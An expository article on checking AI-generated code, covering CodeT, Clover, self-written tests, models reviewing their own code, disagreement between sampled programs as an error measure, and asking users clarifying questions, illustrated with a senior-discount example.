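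1. A model writes many programs from the task's description, 100 in the main experiments.
2. The same model receives the description with an empty function instead of a program and writes up to 500 tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
3. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

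Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs usually differ, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. If both assumptions hold, a correct program can be selected even when correct programs are a minority. For example, if 30 programs are correct and the other 70 are wrong in 70 different ways, the correct group has 30 members and every other group has one.

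The first assumption is weaker than it sounds. Separate samples do not influence each other, but they can still fail on the same inputs. The programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's model also worked without influencing each other, and they still failed together on the hard inputs. If samples from one model reading one description do the same, the second assumption fails.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, a single program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was right 47.0% of the time, and CodeT raised this to 65.8%. A simpler method, which ignored the tests' expected results and returned a program from the largest group with identical outputs, reached 55.1%, so the model's own expected results were useful. On much harder contest problems, CodeT raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use CodeT for comparison, as in *Inference-Time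 Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

### When the wrong group wins

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the shop's till. Seven give the discount to customers aged 65 or over, and three correctly give it only to customers over 65. The model also writes ten tests. Six use ages well away from 65, so both kinds of program pass them. The other four use age 65, and three of those require the discount.

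| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over (wrong) | 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 63 |
| Over 65 (right) | 3 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 21 |

CodeT returns a wrong program. Even if all four tests at age 65 correctly expected the full price, the wrong group would still win by 42 to 30, because the six easy tests add to both scores and the wrong group has more programs. The right group would need at least nine correct tests at age 65 to win. Taking more samples in the same proportions would make the wrong choice more certain.

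Chen and colleagues give two examples from an older model, code-cushman-001. In one, the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. Sixty-one programs did this correctly, while 30 others wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. The incorrect group passed more tests, 226 against 218, and ranked lower only because it had about half as many programs.

In the other example, the wrong group of programs scored highest. The task was to sort a list in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The programs should have added the first and last numbers, but four of them added up the whole list. Those four passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. The three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored 474.

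With the same model, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 tasks, even though the model had written at least one correct program for each. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, overlooked edge cases, missing import statements and similar problems. They attribute the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

CodeT's success rate on HumanEval with code from CodeGen rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when a stronger model, code-davinci-002, wrote the tests instead of CodeGen itself. The stronger model wrote more accurate tests in general, so the gain may have little to do with the tests and code coming from different models.

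### Clover's six comparisons

A formal contract can be added to the comparison. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, start with three texts: a description in ordinary language, a Dafny contract and the code. The verifier first checks the code against the contract. GPT-4 then regenerates the texts from each other, and Clover compares each new version with the original:

- code from the contract, and code from the description
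- a contract from the description
- a description from the contract, and a description from the code

Clover compares two programs by running both on five inputs. It compares two contracts by checking whether Dafny can prove them equivalent, and two descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing. It accepts the program, contract and description only if the verifier's check and all five comparisons succeed.

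The comparisons can expose a weak specification, which the verifier alone cannot do. If the till's contract says only that everyone over 65 gets the discount, GPT-4 might write a program from it that gives everybody the discount, which would not match the original code. A new contract written from the description would probably also say who pays full price, so Dafny could not prove the two contracts equivalent.

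Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct examples (75%) when it made each check once, and 52 (87%) when it repeated each check up to ten times and counted one success as a pass. They also made four faulty variants of each example by changing the description, the contract, both, or the contract and the code. All 240 variants passed verification, but Clover rejected every one, even with up to ten attempts per check. With only 60 examples of each kind, the actual false-acceptance rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 5%.

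Clover also did well at catching GPT-4's own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote both the code and the contract from each description, with 20 attempts per task, and got at least one attempt right for 41 of the 60 tasks. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. This suggests that a model's regenerated texts can expose its own mistakes on short, precisely described tasks.

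The comparisons even found mistakes in a human-written collection. Clover rejected nine of 33 suitable programs, and six of those were faulty. In five, the description contradicted the contract's precondition, for example by allowing empty lists that the contract excluded.

### Three texts with one wrong reading

Sun and colleagues' theory covers one regeneration at a time, for example from a description to a contract. It assumes that the model's most likely translation nearly always has the right meaning. It also assumes that the model produces this translation fairly often and any other particular meaning very rarely.

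Let c be the chance that the model's most likely translation of the first text matches the second even though the two texts really differ in meaning. Let p be the chance that the model's output is as concentrated as the second assumption requires, and u the small chance that it then produces a particular other meaning. The chance of accepting two texts that do not match is at most

c + (1 − c)(1 − p + pu)

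If c and u are both 1% and p is 99%, the limit is about 3%. But if the model always translates "over 65" as "65 or over", c and the limit are both 1 for this requirement, so the theory rules nothing out. The comparison accepts the wrong contract and would reject a correct one, because the regenerated contract contains the same error, which a more consistent model repeats more reliably.

The error rates of the six checks also can't be multiplied to get a combined rate. Correct examples passed all six checks 75% of the time, whereas independent checks with the same individual pass rates would have let through 59%. Sun and colleagues explain that examples that are easy for one check tend to be easy for the others.

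None of the faulty variants changed the description, the contract and the code together. Sun and colleagues left such variants out because three consistent texts describe a correct program for some other task. That is reasonable for a test of consistency, but it doesn't show whether the program does the task the user asked for. They acknowledge that Clover cannot detect an edge case that all three texts miss. They expected such cases to be rare, because models learn from human writing, and had not seen any in their experiments.

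Those experiments left little room for misreading, because every description had to determine a single result for each input. When Richter and Papadakis used vaguer descriptions, one model's programs often all behaved in the same wrong way. Learning from human writing may not help with such descriptions if people commonly misread them too.

Who writes the description also matters. If it contains the shop owner's own words, a reader can still question what the owner meant. If a model first rewrites the request as "customers aged 65 or over", all later comparisons start from that mistake.

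### How often models accept their own wrong code

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' programs performed on tests written by the same model for 200 contest problems. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected results, its programs' pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When it wrote only the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results, the difference was at most 5%. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from wrong expected results that match the programs' wrong outputs, although the two sets of inputs also differed. Models sometimes passed all their own tests on hard problems they had never solved. Still, some programs failed tests that the same model had written, so the tests found some errors.

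Coding agents now run their own tests on their code before they report a task as finished. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed for about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the wrong ones, so passing them was very weak evidence that the code was correct.

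Some of these failures were not misunderstandings of what the software should do. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, often because the agent had used a different function name or the wrong types. An agent's own tests are unlikely to catch this, because they call the function by whatever name the agent chose.

The most direct measurement comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into tasks for agents. In one experiment, four models each wrote tests from a task's specification alone. The researchers ran each model's tests on wrong programs by that same model and on the project developers' correct code.

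| Model | Own wrong code that passed its tests | Correct human code that passed its tests | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.0% | 55.9% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 49.2% | 30.1% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.5% | 35.5% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.5% | 42.2% | 20 |

Tests written by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 accepted wrong code from the same model more often than they accepted correct code written by people. A model that makes the same unstated assumptions in its programs and its tests would likely produce this result. The comparison is rough because only a few projects had wrong code to test, and the figures for correct code cover more projects. GLM-5.2's tests did much better, which suggests that the problem varies greatly between models.

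Cuadron and Gupta also compared how models judge their own code and other models' code. Each of ten models reviewed 109 wrong programs from every model, including itself, and 109 correct programs for the same tasks. Reviewers were not told who had written each program and could write and run tests before deciding.

| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Other models' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
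| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four models the difference was at most five points and could be due to chance.

The three GPT models also rejected a smaller share of their own correct code (14–34%) than of other models' correct code (45–61%). They seem to have favoured their own way of writing programs whether or not the code was correct. A different reviewer would have rejected more of their wrong code, but also more of their correct code.

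No reviewer was reliable. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, accepted 92% of correct programs and 77% of wrong ones. If half the programs are correct, its approval raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to only 54%. Its rejection is much more informative because it lowers that chance from 50% to 25%.

Tests that people wrote are better evidence if they cover the relevant part of the program. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent using Qwen3.6-27B had passed some test. When the agent had run the project's test file for the behaviour in question, its change was correct 72% of the time. The figure was 60% both when it had run only a script of its own and when it had run the project's other tests. A test's relevance seems to have mattered at least as much as who wrote it.

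These measurements concern tests and reviews. Wang and colleagues' experiment on formal contracts used faulty programs written by people, so it doesn't show how often a model's contract would accept the model's own faulty code.

### Tests that leave the mistake untouched

A faulty program can pass its author's tests even when the tests don't share its mistake, because they may never try the relevant case. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) looked for shared misreadings in a coding agent's work and found none. In one case, the agent's document service had to tie certain tokens to a particular user. The agent's code did this correctly in every run, but its tests never checked it. When the researchers changed the code to tie the tokens to a session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed, but a separate verifier caught the fault.

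That study gives the agent's strength and the precision of the specifications as possible reasons why it found no shared misreadings. Its result shows that a false pass doesn't always come from a misunderstanding. The agent had understood the requirement but left a gap in its tests, which a list of the requirement's clauses might have revealed.

But a gap in the tests can also hide a misreading. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that judge other programs' solutions. One judging program by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a different default value. The model supplied the argument in every test that was meant to pass, so the mistake never showed. For eight of the 16 judging programs that the researchers examined closely, the models had tried only solutions that their own unjustified restrictions allowed, so more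 tests of the same kind would also have passed.

Better instructions can close some of these gaps. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote programs for tasks such as adjusting the capacity of an online service, and checks meant to raise an alarm if the program failed. Under the standard instructions, the checks missed at least half of the failures in four kinds of task. Where a program could observe its own results, a one-line rule about those results did better. When OpenAI's Codex was told what the checks were for, it wrote checks that caught all of these failures. The model could evidently recognise the failures, so a shared blind spot does not explain why its earlier checks missed them.

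### What a disagreement proves

If two programs give different results where only one result is correct, at least one program is wrong, even if the same model wrote both and misunderstood the task. Agreement doesn't show that either program is right, since both can give the same wrong result.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measure. For a given task, let E be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong result on a random input, and let D be the chance that two such programs give different results. They can differ only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. Each is wrong with probability E, so

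D ≤ 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, which anyone can measure without knowing the right answers.

In the till example, 70% of the programs give the discount at 65 and 30% do not. Two programs chosen at random disagree about a 65-year-old 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the error rate at that age is at least half that, 21%. The actual error rate is 70%. If the shop's rule were "65 or over", the error rate would be 30%, but the disagreement would be the same. Disagreement therefore shows that some programs are wrong, but not which ones. If all the programs misread the rule, the disagreement is zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate.

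Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks and ran them on about 1,000 generated inputs per task. On average, disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in the MBPP collection and 66% in HumanEval. There were no false alarms, as the formula guarantees when every input has one correct result. If a requirement allows more than one result, two acceptable programs may disagree, which shows that somebody has to settle the requirement.

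Agreement among the ten programs was still some evidence that they were correct. On tasks where the researchers saw no disagreement, the average error rate was 19% in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. But an error rate of 19% is far too high to treat agreement as proof.

Generating more programs helps, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. The cost rose from $1.76 to $8.81 and then $43.95. A cheaper option was to raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more varied. Ten programs per task revealed 54% of the tasks with errors at the lowest temperature tested and 81% at the highest, for almost the same price. The added variety helps in finding misreadings, though a low temperature might be preferable for someone who wants a single good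 program.

### Turning a disagreement into a question

CodeT's scores don't show the most useful information in the till example, that the programs disagree about 65-year-olds. A system could ask the shop owner whether a customer aged exactly 65 pays the full price, instead of choosing the larger group. The answer would eliminate seven of the ten programs. For the sorting task, it could ask whether the list 1, 1, 2 should stay as it is or become 2, 1, 1. The first and last numbers have an odd sum, 3, but the whole list has an even sum, 4, so the answer shows which sum the user meant.

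*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Naik and colleagues, 2022) proposed TiCoder, a system that shows users tests, asks whether the tests match what they want, and uses the answers to narrow down the candidate programs. These questions are easier for users than reading a formal contract because each one concerns a particular input and its result.

In Richter and Papadakis's simulation, the model asked only when its programs disagreed, so it missed the misreadings that all of them shared. A system can show the user a test whether or not the programs disagree. If all ten programs give the discount at 65, the owner can still reject a test that expects it, but only if the system shows that test. So it would make sense to ask about boundary values even when all the programs agree on them.

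Feedback does not need to be detailed to help. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents projects of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the projects on average. When they were told after each wrong step only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the basic failure message for three rounds.

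When making repairs, agents sometimes broke things that had worked, and the proportion of projects in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. False alarms did less harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected correct work from two of the models, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it correct, and rejecting one correct step in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points. A system can therefore question some correct programs without much harm, although each question to a person takes up that person's time.
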